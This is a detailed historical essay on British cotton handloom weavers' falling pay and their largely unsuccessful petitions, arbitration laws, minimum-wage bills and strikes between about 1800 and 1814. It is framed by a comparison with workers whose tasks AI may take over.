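# How Handloom Weavers' Political Demands Shaped Early Industrial Policy, and What Their Record Suggests About AI and Jobs

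## The handloom weavers and the Parliament they petitioned

Handloom weavers made cloth on looms worked by hand and foot, usually at home, for a merchant or manufacturer who supplied the yarn. The number of cotton handloom weavers in Britain grew from about 108,000 in 1788 to about 240,000 in 1820, then fell to about 3,000 by 1862. Their average weekly earnings fell by more than two thirds between 1806 and 1830. From about 1800 to 1841, weavers in Lancashire and Scotland repeatedly asked Parliament for help, above all for a legal minimum rate of pay. Parliament inquired into their distress several times but never enacted one.

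Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, compare the weavers with workers whose tasks artificial intelligence may take over. They argue that workers' gains from a new technology depend on who holds power as well as on what the technology does. The history of one trade in one country cannot prove a forecast about another century, but it can suggest what to look for if its facts are clear. Some of the facts about the weavers are less clear than the standard figures imply.

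### How the trade worked

A loom holds long threads, the warp, under tension. The weaver lifts some of them, passes a shuttle carrying the crosswise thread, the weft, through the gap, beats the new thread tight against the finished cloth, then repeats. Weavers at first threw the shuttle from hand to hand. With John Kay's fly-shuttle of 1738, which cotton weavers adopted mostly after 1760, the weaver jerked a handle and small hammers drove the shuttle across. According to Chapman (1904), in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry*, the device let weavers work faster and let one person weave broad cloths that had previously needed two.

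Many eighteenth-century weavers were small traders who bought yarn, wove it and sold the cloth at market, often while farming a few acres. In the township of Mellor in 1770, by one resident's account, only six or seven of the 50 or 60 farmers raised their rent from the land alone; the rest relied partly on spinning or weaving. Over the century, merchants took over the supply of materials. They supplied warps first, because preparing them required a warping mill, which a single weaver would have used only occasionally and often had no room for. They added the weft once machines made yarn uniform enough for them to trust. From then on, weavers sold their labour instead of cloth. Manufacturers, then known as masters, gave out the yarn and paid a piece rate, which was a set sum for each length of cloth.

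A master weaver owned several looms, and a journeyman who worked one of them received about two thirds of what the manufacturer paid for the cloth. By 1800 many weavers hired their looms. Some worked handlooms under supervision in a manufacturer's shed, which other weavers considered beneath them. But royal commissioners found in 1841 that most weavers were still self-employed. Chapman reports that weavers as a class objected to fixed hours and to anything like discipline. A man working at home could choose when to start and stop, and he valued that choice separately from his pay.

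Handloom weaving prospered because machines sped up spinning. Acemoglu and Johnson report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s. It took 2,000 hours after Samuel Crompton's spinning mule arrived, around 1780, and 300 by about 1795, with power-assisted mules. Weaving had not yet been mechanised to match, so the extra yarn had to be woven on handlooms. Cotton manufacture grew from about 1% of British national output in the early 1780s to 7 or 8% in 1811–1813. Weaving was easy to learn and cost little to start, and thousands of people took it up, many of them former spinners.

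Historians often call the years from about 1780 to 1800 the weavers' golden age, a period associated with earnings of 40 shillings for a four-day week. That figure is better read as what a good weaver could earn on good cloth. The politician John Bright recalled in a speech that his father, newly out of his apprenticeship in about 1796, earned six shillings a week at the loom. But William Radcliffe, a weaver who became a manufacturer, maintained that any careful young man could then save enough from weaving to become one too. Both recollections appear in Chapman, and both may be accurate, since pay varied enormously from one weaver to the next.

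### Earnings, weavers and power looms

Before 1971, a British pound was worth 20 shillings (s) and a shilling was worth 12 pence (d). A pound was therefore 240d, and 26s 8d was 320d.

Acemoglu and Johnson take their figures for the number and earnings of cotton weavers from the statistician George Wood, who compiled them in 1910. The table shows these alongside the usual counts of power looms, the water- or steam-driven looms that factories installed. The power-loom count for 1829 comes from Chapman. A dash means that neither work gives a figure for that year.

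| Year | Handloom weavers | Average weekly earnings | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240d (20s) | – |
| 1813 | 212,000 | – | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99d (8s 3d) | 14,150 |
| 1829 | 240,000 | – | 55,500 |
| 1830 | 240,000 | 75d (6s 3d) | – |
| 1833 | 213,000 | – | at least 100,000 |

Handloom weavers' earnings fell by 59% between 1806 and 1820, while the wages of factory operatives, who worked in the mills, rose from 121d to 124d. Weavers had earned twice as much as factory operatives in 1806, but by 1820 they earned a fifth less than operatives did. The number of weavers still rose by 56,000 over the period.

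Power looms were rare for most of that time, with one for every 17 handloom weavers in 1820. Edmund Cartwright had invented the power loom in the 1780s, but early models had to stop often so that someone could paste and smooth the warp, and they kept running uselessly after a thread broke. As late as 1819, the Manchester manufacturer John Kennedy doubted whether the labour saved covered the cost of the machinery. The number of looms understates the competition, because by the mid-1820s one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much cloth as a cottage weaver, according to an estimate that Acemoglu and Johnson repeat. Even so, most of the recorded fall in pay happened before most of the machines were installed, and historians still dispute its cause.

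The headcounts are rough. The figure of 240,000 is a round contemporary estimate. Chapman gives it as the number of handlooms and Wood as the number of weavers. Estimates for the early 1830s range from 200,000 to 250,000.

The earnings are harder still to pin down, because nobody paid weavers by the week. A weekly figure has to come from a sum:

weekly earnings = (piece rate × pieces finished in a week) − the weaver's costs

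Surviving records give the piece rate for many cloths but seldom the other two terms. Output depended on the weaver's skill and hours, and on whether a spouse or children helped. It probably also rose as rates fell, since weavers tried to make up the loss by working longer. By the 1830s observers described days of 14 to 16 hours, six days a week. If output did rise, weekly earnings fell less than the rate did, but weavers were also worse off because of the longer hours, which neither figure measures.

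The piece was not a fixed unit either. Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* cites evidence from 1808 that a piece representing two weeks' work paid 50 shillings in 1797 and 18 in 1808, a fall from 25 shillings a week to nine. But masters had lengthened the piece in the meantime, so weekly pay in 1808 was below nine shillings. Even nine shillings is less than half of Wood's average for 1806. A different cloth or a bad year for trade could account for the gap, but the published averages do not show whether either did.

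According to Wood's figures, which Acemoglu and Johnson reprint, a family of six near Colne, in Lancashire, earned 52 shillings a week in 1814 and paid 5s 3d of it, or a tenth, for loom repairs, rent and similar charges. In 1833 the family could earn 12 shillings, and the same charges took 4s 3d, more than a third. Because the charges fell much less than earnings, the amount left for food and clothing fell proportionally more than earnings did, from 46s 9d to 7s 9d.

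Much of the evidence comes from parliamentary inquiries that weavers had petitioned for, and witnesses who wanted relief had a reason to describe their situation at its worst. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this point but note that people with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline. The direction and rough size of the fall are well established, though the exact figures in pence are uncertain.

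### What a week's pay would buy

A fall in money earnings could in principle reflect nothing more than falling prices. The Commons select committee of 1835 on the weavers' petitions met this difficulty by converting pay into food. For 1797 to 1804 it took a weekly income of nearly 27 shillings and listed what the whole sum would buy if the weaver spent it on one food only: 100 lb of flour, or 142 lb of oatmeal, or 826 lb of potatoes, or 55 lb of butcher's meat. It then averaged the four:

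(100 + 142 + 826 + 55) ÷ 4 = 1,123 ÷ 4 = 280.75, or about 281 lb

The result is the total weight of food a weaver could buy by spending a quarter of the week's pay on each item. Potatoes make up nearly three quarters of that weight.

On 28 July 1835 John Maxwell, the MP for Lanarkshire, used the number in the House of Commons. According to Hansard, the printed record of debates, he said that a weaver's wage of 26 or 27 shillings in 1797 had bought 281 pounds of flour as well as all the other necessaries of life. Either Maxwell or the reporter had mistaken an average of four foods for an amount of flour. If 26s 8d (320d) bought 100 lb of flour, it cost 3.2d a pound, and 281 lb would have cost about 75 shillings, nearly three weeks' pay. Maxwell's figure for 1834, 81 lb of flour on 5s 6d a week, looks like the same mistake. At 2d a pound, roughly the price a few years earlier, 5s 6d would have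 bought 33 lb.

Single foods give a cleaner comparison. Schulze-Gaevernitz's *The Cotton Trade in England and on the Continent* reproduces figures for weavers of average-quality goods at Bolton from the evidence to the earlier committee of 1834.

| Period | Weekly pay | Flour it would buy | Oatmeal it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1797–1804 | 26s 8d | 100 lb | 142 lb |
| 1804–1811 | 20s 0d | 79 lb | 115 lb |
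| 1811–1818 | 14s 7d | 60 lb | 79 lb |
| 1818–1825 | 8s 9d | 48 lb | 64 lb |
| 1825–1832 | 6s 4d | 38 lb | 48 lb |

From the first period to the last, pay fell by 76%, but flour also became cheaper, so the amount of flour that pay would buy fell by 62%. By 1818–1825, what a week's pay would buy had fallen by 52% measured in flour, 55% in oatmeal, and 63% on the committee's four-food average, which dropped from 281 lb to 103 lb. An advocate would naturally quote the average, because the fall is largest on that measure. On any of these measures, a week's weaving bought less than half of what it had bought a generation before.

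The figures do not show what weavers actually ate, since no family could spend its whole income on flour and still pay rent. They also do not account for longer hours. They cover only one class of cloth in one town, and its weavers were comparatively fortunate. Schulze-Gaevernitz points out that power looms did not yet make these goods, and that some weavers earned as little as two or three shillings a week. The Bolton pay closely matches Wood's national series, at 20 shillings in the years around 1806 and a little over six around 1830, but this match is weaker support than it seems because Wood drew on the same parliamentary inquiries.

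### Votes and combinations

Very few weavers could vote for the Parliament they petitioned. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, fewer than one adult man in ten could vote before the Reform Act of 1832. Women and everyone under 21 had no vote, and they made up about 75% of the population, according to History of Parliament's *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?* (2026). If that share was roughly the same earlier in the century, fewer than one person in 40 could vote before 1832.

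No precise count exists because each constituency had its own rules about who could vote, some based on personal wealth or membership of a town corporation, and officials kept no systematic register of voters until 1832. ECPPEC's *An introduction to how many people could, and did, vote in the eighteenth century*, from a research project at Newcastle University, adds that surviving poll books list only those who turned out, and that old age, bad weather, distance or intimidation could keep eligible voters away.

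Parliamentary seats were distributed as unevenly as the vote. Old Sarum, with a handful of electors, sent members to the Commons, while Manchester, the commercial centre of the cotton trade, had no seat of its own until the 1832 Act moved seats to the industrial towns, as UK Parliament's *1832 The Great Reform Act* explains. Landowners dominated the Commons. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that when the cotton districts began to gain political influence, it went first to factory owners, whose interests clashed with the workers' more directly than the aristocracy's did.

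Weavers also could not lawfully bargain as a group. From 1799 to 1824 the Combination Acts made it a crime for workers to act together over pay, then called combination. James Dunlop, a Glasgow mill owner representing the master spinners of Renfrewshire, told the Select Committee on Artizans and Machinery in 1824 that the law barred workmen from combining to raise their wages or to regulate their wages or hours, but he called it "quite inefficient". An employer had little reason to understate the law's usefulness, so the remark is good evidence that some workers combined anyway, at the risk of prosecution. Employers ran little such risk. Acemoglu and Johnson cite contemporary reports that factory owners agreed among themselves not to hire anyone who had left another local mill, and the government did not enforce the combination laws against them.

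A weaver who thought a rate too low could therefore only refuse the work alone, and a neighbour could then take it. But thousands of weavers could lawfully join in asking Parliament to fix the rate. In the 1835 debate, after Parliament had repealed the Combination Acts, Mr Clay opposed regulation on the grounds that weavers needed no statute because they were free to combine to any extent they liked. That freedom was worth less to weavers than to workers under one factory roof, because weavers worked in scattered cottages and newcomers could learn their trade quickly.

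### What the Commons could do with a petition

People without the vote could sign a petition, but only an MP could present it to the House. According to Hansard, Colonel Torrens presented three petitions from Bolton and its neighbourhood on 5 March 1834, all asking for a select committee on the weavers' distress. One had 10,000 signatures, another came from the magistrates, the boroughreeve (the town's chief officer) and the clergy, and the third came from 45 manufacturers. Besides the weavers' numbers, the request had the backing of local officials, clergy and manufacturers, whose standing counted with a House of property owners.

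Petitioners could not count on their own MP's support. John Bowring sat for a Scottish constituency with many handloom weavers, who had petitioned for local boards with power to regulate wages. In the July 1835 debate, Bowring condemned the plan at length but, out of deference to the weavers' wishes, declined to vote against it. According to Hansard, he also complained that public money had been spent on printing some of their proposals.

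Once an MP had presented a petition, the House could refuse to receive it. More often it let the petition "lie on the table", which meant that the clerks kept the document and nobody had to do anything further. An MP who wanted more had to raise the matter again, as John Fielden did in December 1837, ten days after presenting a petition about distress in Manchester. The petitioners had sent visitors to survey 876 families, 3,274 people in all, who lived on the earnings of 1,740 looms, and Hansard records Fielden presenting the results to the House.

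The House could also refer a petition to a select committee of members, who examined witnesses and reported back. It referred petitions from Manchester, Bolton, Paisley and the surrounding Scottish counties to one such committee, whose report came before members on 13 June 1811 and appears in Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*. Referral got the weavers a hearing and put their evidence into print, but it did not oblige the House to act. A committee could find against the petitioners, as the 1811 committee did, or find for them and be ignored. After the 1834 inquiry, Maxwell had to move for the committee's reappointment, and he did so in March 1835 with a fresh petition from 12,000 weavers at Perth, according to Hansard.

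Only an Act of Parliament could bind an employer. To introduce a bill, a member first had to ask the House for leave, a request that members could debate and vote on. The bill then needed the agreement of both Houses and the royal assent. Maxwell asked for leave in July 1835, after the committee had recommended a minimum wage. Poulett Thomson, replying for the government, urged members to reject the bill "in its very first stage". Thomson argued that the weavers would be better off the sooner Parliament ended their "delusion" that it might fix their wages.

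## Wage arbitration and minimum-wage bills, 1800 to 1814

In 1800, a generation before Maxwell's bill, weavers obtained an Act of Parliament that seemed to cover their pay. It let a weaver or a master take a dispute over a price to arbitrators, whose decision bound them both, but it set no rates. Amulree (1929), a former president of Britain's Industrial Court, describes it as the first Act of general application to prescribe a system of industrial arbitration.

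### The Arbitration Act of 1800

The campaign for the Act began at Bolton in May 1799, when an association of weavers from more than a dozen Lancashire and Cheshire towns and villages published an appeal. The appeal described an imaginary weaver who married in 1792, when a master paid him 22 shillings for 44 yards of cloth. By 1799 he had five or six children and received 11 shillings for 60 yards. His pay per yard had fallen 63%, from 6d to 2.2d. The weavers aimed this part of the appeal at landowners, whose poor rates rose when weavers could not support their families.

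In March 1800 the House of Commons received separate petitions from weavers and manufacturers. The weavers blamed their low pay on a secret combination among the masters, while the manufacturers did not mention falling pay. Both groups wanted a quicker way to settle wages, because going to law cost more than most disputes were worth. Thomas Beaumont told a Commons committee that he had agreed to weave fancy muslin at 15d a yard. The master cut the price soon after Beaumont started and then paid only 12d for the first piece. Beaumont also described a weaver who took his master before the magistrates. The magistrates could not judge the cloth and sent the case to quarter sessions, the county court they held four times a year. The weaver could not afford to continue and lost his wages.

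The Act applied to the cotton trade in England from 1 August 1800. A case went through these steps:

1. Either the weaver or the master demanded arbitration. Anyone who refused for two days to take part owed the other side £10, and a magistrate could jail a person who did not pay for two to three months.
2. Each side chose its own arbitrator.
3. The arbitrators questioned both parties and their witnesses on oath. They had three days to sign an award.
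4. If they could not agree, they took the disputed points to a local magistrate, who had three more days to decide.
5. The decision was final, with no appeal.

Arbitrators could rule on damaged or late work, the length of a piece, or payment for equipment that a new pattern required. They could also settle the price of work "done, or to be done", including any "reduction or advance of wages". The words "to be done" mattered most because, on a plain reading, they allowed a weaver who thought the rate for the next piece too low to ask arbitrators for a higher one.

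In the same month, Parliament took those words out of the bill that became the Combination Act of 1800, which renewed the ban on combinations. A Commons committee had added arbitration clauses for all trades, modelled on the cotton bill. Sir John Mitford, the Attorney General, objected that the clauses would in practice fix wages, and members then narrowed them to work "actually done". The narrower clauses protected workers whose masters broke a bargain but did not help anyone negotiate a better one. The cotton Act kept the wider wording and became law one day before the Combination Act.

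### Nine hundred claims at Whitefield

Weavers at Whitefield, near Bury, soon tested the wider wording. Their masters had cut the rate per yard while food prices nearly doubled. When the weavers asked for a meeting, the masters reportedly told them to "go to Holcroft and his new Act". James Holcroft, secretary of the weavers' association, was the Act's best-known advocate.

A barrister named Gurney advised the weavers in the dispute that they could not bring a single case against all the masters, but that each weaver could demand arbitration over work to be done. About 900 weavers then put in separate claims.

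The masters called this an abuse of the Act. The two sides shared the fee for a second legal opinion, which agreed with Gurney's. The masters then put a different question to a third lawyer, Edward Law, later Lord Chief Justice, asking whether the Act allowed weavers to regulate wages. Law advised that it did not. Both sides finally referred the matter to the magistrates. According to Amulree, the magistrates apparently reasoned that so many claims, brought at one time in one district for one purpose, were an attempt to regulate wages, which the Act did not provide for. Amulree had the court's files searched and found no record of the case. The story therefore depends on what Holcroft and other witnesses later told a Commons committee, and their accounts conflict in places.

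After this decision a weaver could in theory still dispute the price of the next piece, as long as hundreds of neighbours were not disputing it too. But a weaver acting alone had little to gain. Amulree writes that offering workers arbitration in exchange for their right to combine was like "giving a man a bicycle to make up for the loss of his legs". He doubts that many workers have ever been independent enough to demand arbitration over a job they have only been offered.

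The Act was used, however. Holcroft had arbitrated about 1,200 claims, Thomas Thorpe 200, Richard Needham 100, and two other men 20 each. Excluding the roughly 900 claims from Whitefield, the five men had handled about 640. Some of these may be double-counted, since every case had two arbitrators, but the list also omits all other arbitrators.

But Henry Addington, the prime minister and Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the Commons in February 1804 that the Act "soon ceased to be acted upon", according to Hansard. Both accounts could be true if most of the cases came early. Law advised the masters before he became Attorney General in 1801, so the Whitefield dispute probably began within months of the Act. Once the magistrates had ruled, weavers had much less reason to use the Act. The counts also measure claims, and a weaver could win an award without being paid.

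### How masters avoided arbitration, and the amendment of 1804

The Act required a master to name an arbitrator, but not one who would attend. In the 1804 debate George Rose, an MP who took up the weavers' cause several times, told the Commons that some masters had named men who lived 300 miles away and had chosen meeting places just as distant. The Act had no remedy for this, so such cases stopped.

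Some of those who acted for weavers also abused the system. One witness described an Irish deserter who travelled from district to district looking for cases, charging half a guinea (10s 6d) for each. Many other arbitrators took no fee. Another witness said the more respectable manufacturers had dealt with claims very fairly.

A select committee reported in March 1804 that the Act had not produced the expected benefits. Parliament amended it that year along the lines the committee proposed. The parties could now send a dispute straight to a magistrate. If they did not, magistrates would nominate four local people, two masters (or masters' agents or foremen) and two workmen, and each party would choose one. If one party chose nobody, or chose someone who would not act, the other party's arbitrator could decide the case alone. Anyone who disobeyed an award faced a £10 penalty.

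The amendment dealt with the arbitrator 300 miles away, but not with the Whitefield decision. It also gave magistrates more say over who heard a case. This suited the masters, who, according to Rose, objected to interference from anyone but a magistrate. Weavers complained that magistrates came from a class that tended to see disputes as employers did. In 1813 weavers at Bolton told Parliament that masters were still evading the law, and that quarter sessions had not confirmed a single conviction of an employer.

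Historians have judged the amended system by different tests. Cunningham, in *The Industrial Revolution*, considers the 1804 Act no more successful than the original. Amulree thinks it worked satisfactorily within a limited range, for small quarrels over spoiled cloth, bad yarn or the cost of changing a pattern. These views are compatible, because Cunningham is judging whether the Act held up wages and Amulree whether it settled disputes. Weavers in Scotland and Ireland petitioned for similar Acts and obtained them in 1803 and 1813, which suggests they saw some value in the system. But by 1808 few English weavers can have expected arbitration to raise their rates.

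### The minimum-wage bill of 1808

They asked instead for a legal minimum wage. On 19 May 1808 Rose moved for leave to bring in a bill that would set a minimum piece rate, but only in the places that had petitioned. Hansard records that he began by saying he acted "not from a conviction of the propriety of fixing the minimum of wages" but to meet the wishes of a large and respectable class of people who were bearing great hardship patiently.

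Rose also said that the masters consented. Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer and father of the future prime minister, replied that this could be true only "in a very limited degree". He predicted that manufacturers would soon ask the House for protection from the bill.

Evidence given to a select committee in 1808 supports Rose, at least for the area around Bolton. One witness said that Bolton's leading manufacturers generally wanted a minimum wage, its smaller manufacturers had generally petitioned for one, and very few objected. Another witness, a Mr Ainsworth, whose evidence *The Industrial Revolution* reprints, said that new firms were selling cloth for less than it cost to make, so established manufacturers had to cut wages to compete. He said three, four or five of these new firms went bankrupt around Bolton each year, but by then they had already lowered the price. A legal minimum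 would have stopped competitors from undercutting a manufacturer by paying their weavers less. This evidence comes from only one part of Lancashire, so Peel may still have been right about manufacturers elsewhere.

Members made several arguments against the bill. Davies Giddy, a Cornish MP, thought weavers were poor partly because their wages had once been too high, which had drawn more people into weaving than the trade could support. He thought a minimum would encourage parents to bring up still more children as weavers. Lord Milton and Peel expected masters to respond by dismissing workers. Spencer Perceval, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, agreed and added that only the best workers would keep their places, because the bill would not increase the amount of work.

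Mr Thompson said that Rose ought to equalise the workmen's abilities before fixing their wages. Rose answered that he meant to fix the price of the work, not of the worker's time. This met part of Thompson's objection, since a slow weaver would earn less than a quick one, but it did not answer Perceval. A master who had to pay everyone the same price for a piece would still prefer to employ the weavers who made it best.

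Other speakers thought the bill mistook the cause of the distress. Peel blamed the closing of foreign markets during the war with France, and said masters were suffering from it even more than their men. Alexander Baring, a merchant banker, blamed the Orders in Council, Britain's own wartime restrictions on trade. If either was right, a minimum wage could have changed how the loss was shared but not restored demand for cloth.

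Nobody in the debate defended a legal minimum wage on principle. Perceval said it was better for the weavers to be disappointed after a discussion than for Rose to refuse to raise the matter. Rose withdrew the motion the same day, so the House never voted on it and no bill was introduced.

### The Manchester strike

Weavers in Manchester went on strike that month, and *The Times* was reporting on it by 27 May. HiSCoD's *Évènement à Manchester en mai 1808*, an entry in a database of historical social conflicts, records several thousand participants. The timing suggests they were responding to the debate, though the entry classifies the strike only as a labour dispute.

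Strikers marched in from a neighbouring town and held mass meetings every day. They took the shuttles from people still working, who could not weave without them, and sent home anyone they found carrying finished cloth. Some dropped vitriol, a strong acid, through cracks in windows to ruin the work inside. Rumours of a settlement spread, and someone printed pamphlets to assure the weavers there was no agreement.

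Troops came into Manchester from all around. After a reading of the Riot Act, which gave a crowd legal notice to disperse, soldiers charged and fired at the strikers. The authorities arrested a number of people, many of them Irish. In the evening a crowd freed the prisoners and set fire to the gaol. HiSCoD nevertheless describes the strike as generally involving little violence. Its entry records no settlement with the masters and no sentences for those arrested.

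### The petitions of 1809 and 1811

On 24 February 1809 the Commons received another petition for a minimum wage, this time from cotton workers in Lancashire. Giddy moved at once to dismiss it. According to Hansard, he argued that the price of labour, food or anything else must change with local and temporary conditions, and that any law fixing a minimum or a maximum was therefore ruinous. He cited revolutionary France, where Robespierre's government had set maximum prices for food, with "dreadful consequences". He also thought it kinder to refuse quickly, because Parliament would never agree and the petitioners would waste less time and money if they knew that sooner.

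The French example did not fit the weavers' case very well, because a ceiling on food prices gives farmers a reason to sell less, whereas the risk of a minimum wage is that masters will employ fewer people. Giddy also predicted that a minimum would throw immense numbers of the petitioners out of work, but events in France were no evidence for this.

Perceval agreed that the House could not grant the request, but thought dismissal would look harsh towards people exercising a right that every subject shared. Members let the petition lie on the table. Rose suggested letting magistrates at quarter sessions set rates, as they already did for London's silk weavers, though he called a maximum or minimum "totally inadmissible" in the same speech. He apparently saw a difference between a figure fixed in a statute and a rate that magistrates could revise. Revisable rates would have partly answered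 Giddy's point about changing conditions, but the House did not take up the idea. A select committee that reported in 1809 found a minimum wrong in principle, impracticable and, if it could be done, likely to have "the most fatal consequences".

The Manchester, Bolton and Paisley petitions of 1811 produced a broader set of proposals. The committee's report in Hansard does not list these proposals, but they are clear from its objections. Some proposals would have limited the number of people in the trade. The committee replied that such limits would leave masters short of workers in good years and tie workers to a failing trade in bad ones. Other proposals would have restricted labour-saving machinery, and the committee answered that the same reasoning could once have kept out the loom.

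The committee also considered grants of public money, and rejected these most firmly of all because it thought they would raise unlimited expectations among other groups in distress and upset the balance of employment between trades. The members acknowledged that the weavers were suffering, and attributed the distress to a fall in sales of cotton goods.

The committee's general principle was the "perfect liberty of every individual" to sell his labour on whatever terms he thought best. A different Commons committee had already identified a problem with this principle in 1806, when it considered a petition from calico printers, who printed patterns on cotton cloth. It pointed out that the law punished workers who combined, while masters could combine with little danger of detection. It concluded that Parliament should either abolish all such restrictions or add a new one to counteract the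 harm, but Parliament had done neither by 1811.

### The Scottish price case and the strike of 1812

Weavers in Scotland asked magistrates to fix their wages under old Scottish laws, including one of 1617, that Parliament had never repealed, so they needed no new Act. Murray (1976) describes the dispute in *A Social History of the Scottish Handloom Weavers, 1790-1850*. Much of the account comes from John Wilson, the secretary of the weavers' committee, who published a history of the dispute in 1838.

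The weavers were unusually well organised. In June 1809, delegates meeting in Glasgow agreed rules for a national association, with committees in Glasgow, Paisley and Perth and links to weavers in England and Ireland. Its aims were to require a seven-year apprenticeship, stop fraud and the theft of materials, and have magistrates set reasonable rates of pay.

Early in 1812 the weavers' leaders met the main Glasgow manufacturers in the presence of the Lord Provost, head of the city's government. The city authorities refused to regulate prices. On the advice of Francis Jeffrey and Henry Cockburn, two eminent Edinburgh lawyers, the weavers then brought a case against a number of manufacturers before the justices of the peace. The justices heard a great many witnesses and found the weavers' rates "moderate and reasonable". After more litigation the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court,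 confirmed that justices had the power to fix wages.

But the court's judgment did not compel the manufacturers to pay the rates it had upheld, and they went on paying the lower ones. According to Amulree, the Act of 1617 had empowered justices both to fix wages and to make employers pay them. If the weavers were relying on that Act, as seems likely, the courts had the power to enforce the rates but did not use it.

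Delegates from Lanark, Ayr, Renfrew, Dumbarton and Stirling then voted unanimously to strike, despite the objections of the sheriff, the local judge. They believed a strike would be lawful. In a case about paper-makers at Dalkeith, the Lord Justice Clerk, one of Scotland's most senior judges, had said that workers could strike in any numbers once justices had approved their prices.

About 20,000 looms stopped almost immediately, and contemporaries put the total at 40,000 within days. The second figure looks high, because Murray quotes a modern estimate of only 35,000 handloom weavers in 1810 in the west of Scotland, the centre of the cotton trade. The strike spread as far as Aberdeen, so looms elsewhere could account for some of the difference. Even if only 20,000 looms stopped, more than half of the region's weavers would have been on strike.

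Strikers could not get poor relief, which in Scotland supported adults only if they were too old or ill to work. Their families lived on savings, loans from weavers' friendly societies (mutual insurance clubs), and gifts from other trades. Woollen weavers at Galashiels and stocking weavers at Selkirk collected about 2s 6d a head. The strikers pressed beamers, who wound the warp for the loom, not to serve anyone who kept working, and sometimes took away the tools needed to set up a loom. Officials complained of intimidation and of damage to looms and cloth, but Murray finds no evidence that strikers used violence to enforce the stoppage. The lawyer J. J. Dillon suspected that some weavers claimed intimidation to avoid telling their masters they had stopped work by choice.

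The money ran out early in 1813, after about twelve weeks, and the weavers went back at the old rates. Prosecutors charged fourteen members of the central and local committees. Seven went to prison, four fled and three never stood trial. The union dissolved owing money to the court. When its leaders tried to recover the money from the districts that had supported them, a sheriff refused to hear the claim because the union had been an illegal body. The committee members paid between 30 and 40 shillings each, which was several weeks' earnings for many weavers at the time.

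The verdict changed, or at least clarified, the law. Until then, lawyers had disagreed about whether the Combination Acts applied in Scotland, because Parliament had not adapted them to Scottish procedure. Many eminent lawyers thought the committee's actions were not criminal. The 1813 decision made combination criminal if workers used any compulsion against employers, and it treated a strike as compulsion. Murray finds no attempt to organise Scottish weavers on a similar scale until 1824, when Parliament repealed the Combination Acts. Falling wages after 1813 also made it harder to keep a union going.

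### The repeals of 1813 and 1814

English weavers had meanwhile found a wage law, the Statute of Artificers of 1562, which required magistrates to meet every Easter and set wages for the year. It punished only people who paid or took more than the set rate. An Act of 1603 required a clothier who paid weavers less than the rate to give each of them ten shillings. Magistrates had almost stopped setting wages by the middle of the eighteenth century, and in 1795 a farming journal printed a Lancashire wage list from 1725 as a historical curiosity.

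In 1812 weavers began asking magistrates to set rates under these laws again. Weavers at Bolton said the magistrates had received their applications graciously at the last quarter sessions, and hoped to have a rate by Easter 1813. They put average earnings in the trade at no more than five shillings a week. The Bolton figures from the 1834 inquiry are nearly three times as high for these years. The petitioners probably chose a low figure, though their figure covered cotton weavers in general and only the previous thirty months.

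The government moved quickly to stop them. A Commons committee recommended repeal on 17 February 1813, and Lord Castlereagh, the Foreign Secretary, introduced a bill two days later. Weavers in Scotland and in 21 places in and around Lancashire petitioned against it. Amulree found no Lancashire petition in its favour. The House took no action on the petitions and passed the bill on 22 March. It became law on 15 April, just in time for the Easter sessions. The Act ended magistrates' power to set wages in England and Scotland and cancelled any orders they had already made. It was going through Parliament while the Scottish strike leaders were on trial, and it repealed the laws they had based their case on.

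Lord Sidmouth, the Home Secretary, told the House of Lords that until recently even magistrates had not known that the Elizabethan law existed. Amulree shows that this was wrong. Magistrates in Berkshire had considered using the law in 1795, the Commons had debated it more than once, and the standard handbook for magistrates discussed it at length. Sidmouth was more candid about the reason for repeal, saying that there might have been no need for it if the law had stayed out of use, but some people had lately tried to put the law into effect. The Bolton weavers had asked Parliament for another law to protect their wages if it repealed this one, but Parliament ignored the request.

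In 1814 Parliament also repealed the statute's apprenticeship rules, which had required people to serve seven years before practising the trades it covered. Enforcing such a rule in cotton weaving would have slowed the arrival of newcomers, whose competition for work made it easier for masters to cut rates. The Scottish weavers' union had wanted a seven-year rule for much the same purpose. English weavers could no longer ask a magistrate to set a rate or use the old statute to limit entry to the trade, and the Combination Acts still made it a crime to pursue either aim through a union.

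### Drafting, enforcement and political will

Enforcement failed at Whitefield and in Scotland when a decision could have raised pay across a whole district. At Whitefield the law's wording favored the weavers, but the magistrates would not apply it to 900 claims at once. The Scottish courts approved a set of rates and then left manufacturers free to ignore them. Bad drafting accounts for only a small part of this record. It allowed masters to name arbitrators who would never appear, and Parliament corrected it within four years.

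The requests of 1808, 1809 and 1811 failed for lack of political will, before anyone had to draft a clause or enforce a rate. The repeal of 1813 is stronger evidence of Parliament's attitude, because members could have kept the existing law by doing nothing. They were still willing to help weavers collect money their masters owed. In July 1813, less than three months after the repeal, Parliament passed an arbitration Act for Ireland's cotton weavers, but a clause stated that the Act gave magistrates no power to "regulate or prescribe the Rate of Wages".

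## Machine breaking, mass protest and their suppression

In 1811 and 1812, while weavers in Scotland were still taking their masters to court, workers in three English textile districts attacked machinery. They all became known as Luddites, after Ned Ludd, a probably legendary apprentice said to have smashed his knitting frame with a hammer. But they belonged to different trades and made different demands. The machines competed with handloom weavers only in Lancashire and Cheshire.

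The three districts did share a slump. Randall (2006), in *‘Engines of Mischief’*, traces it partly to Britain's wartime blockade of France, which led the United States to close its ports to British ships in 1809. Cotton and woollen manufacturers lost an important market. Poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 also raised food prices while work was becoming scarcer.

### What each group wanted

Framework knitters in the East Midlands made stockings on hand-operated frames, which most of them rented. Some hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work, also used a wider frame that produced flat cloth. Knitters had long accepted wide frames for other garments, but they objected when hosiers began to cut the cloth into stocking shapes and sew it up, because these "cut-ups" took little skill to make and, in the knitters' view, were shoddy and discredited the trade. A letter in Ludd's name, which included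 a drawing of a gallows, warned the hosier George Rowbottom to give out only work of full price, fashion and size.

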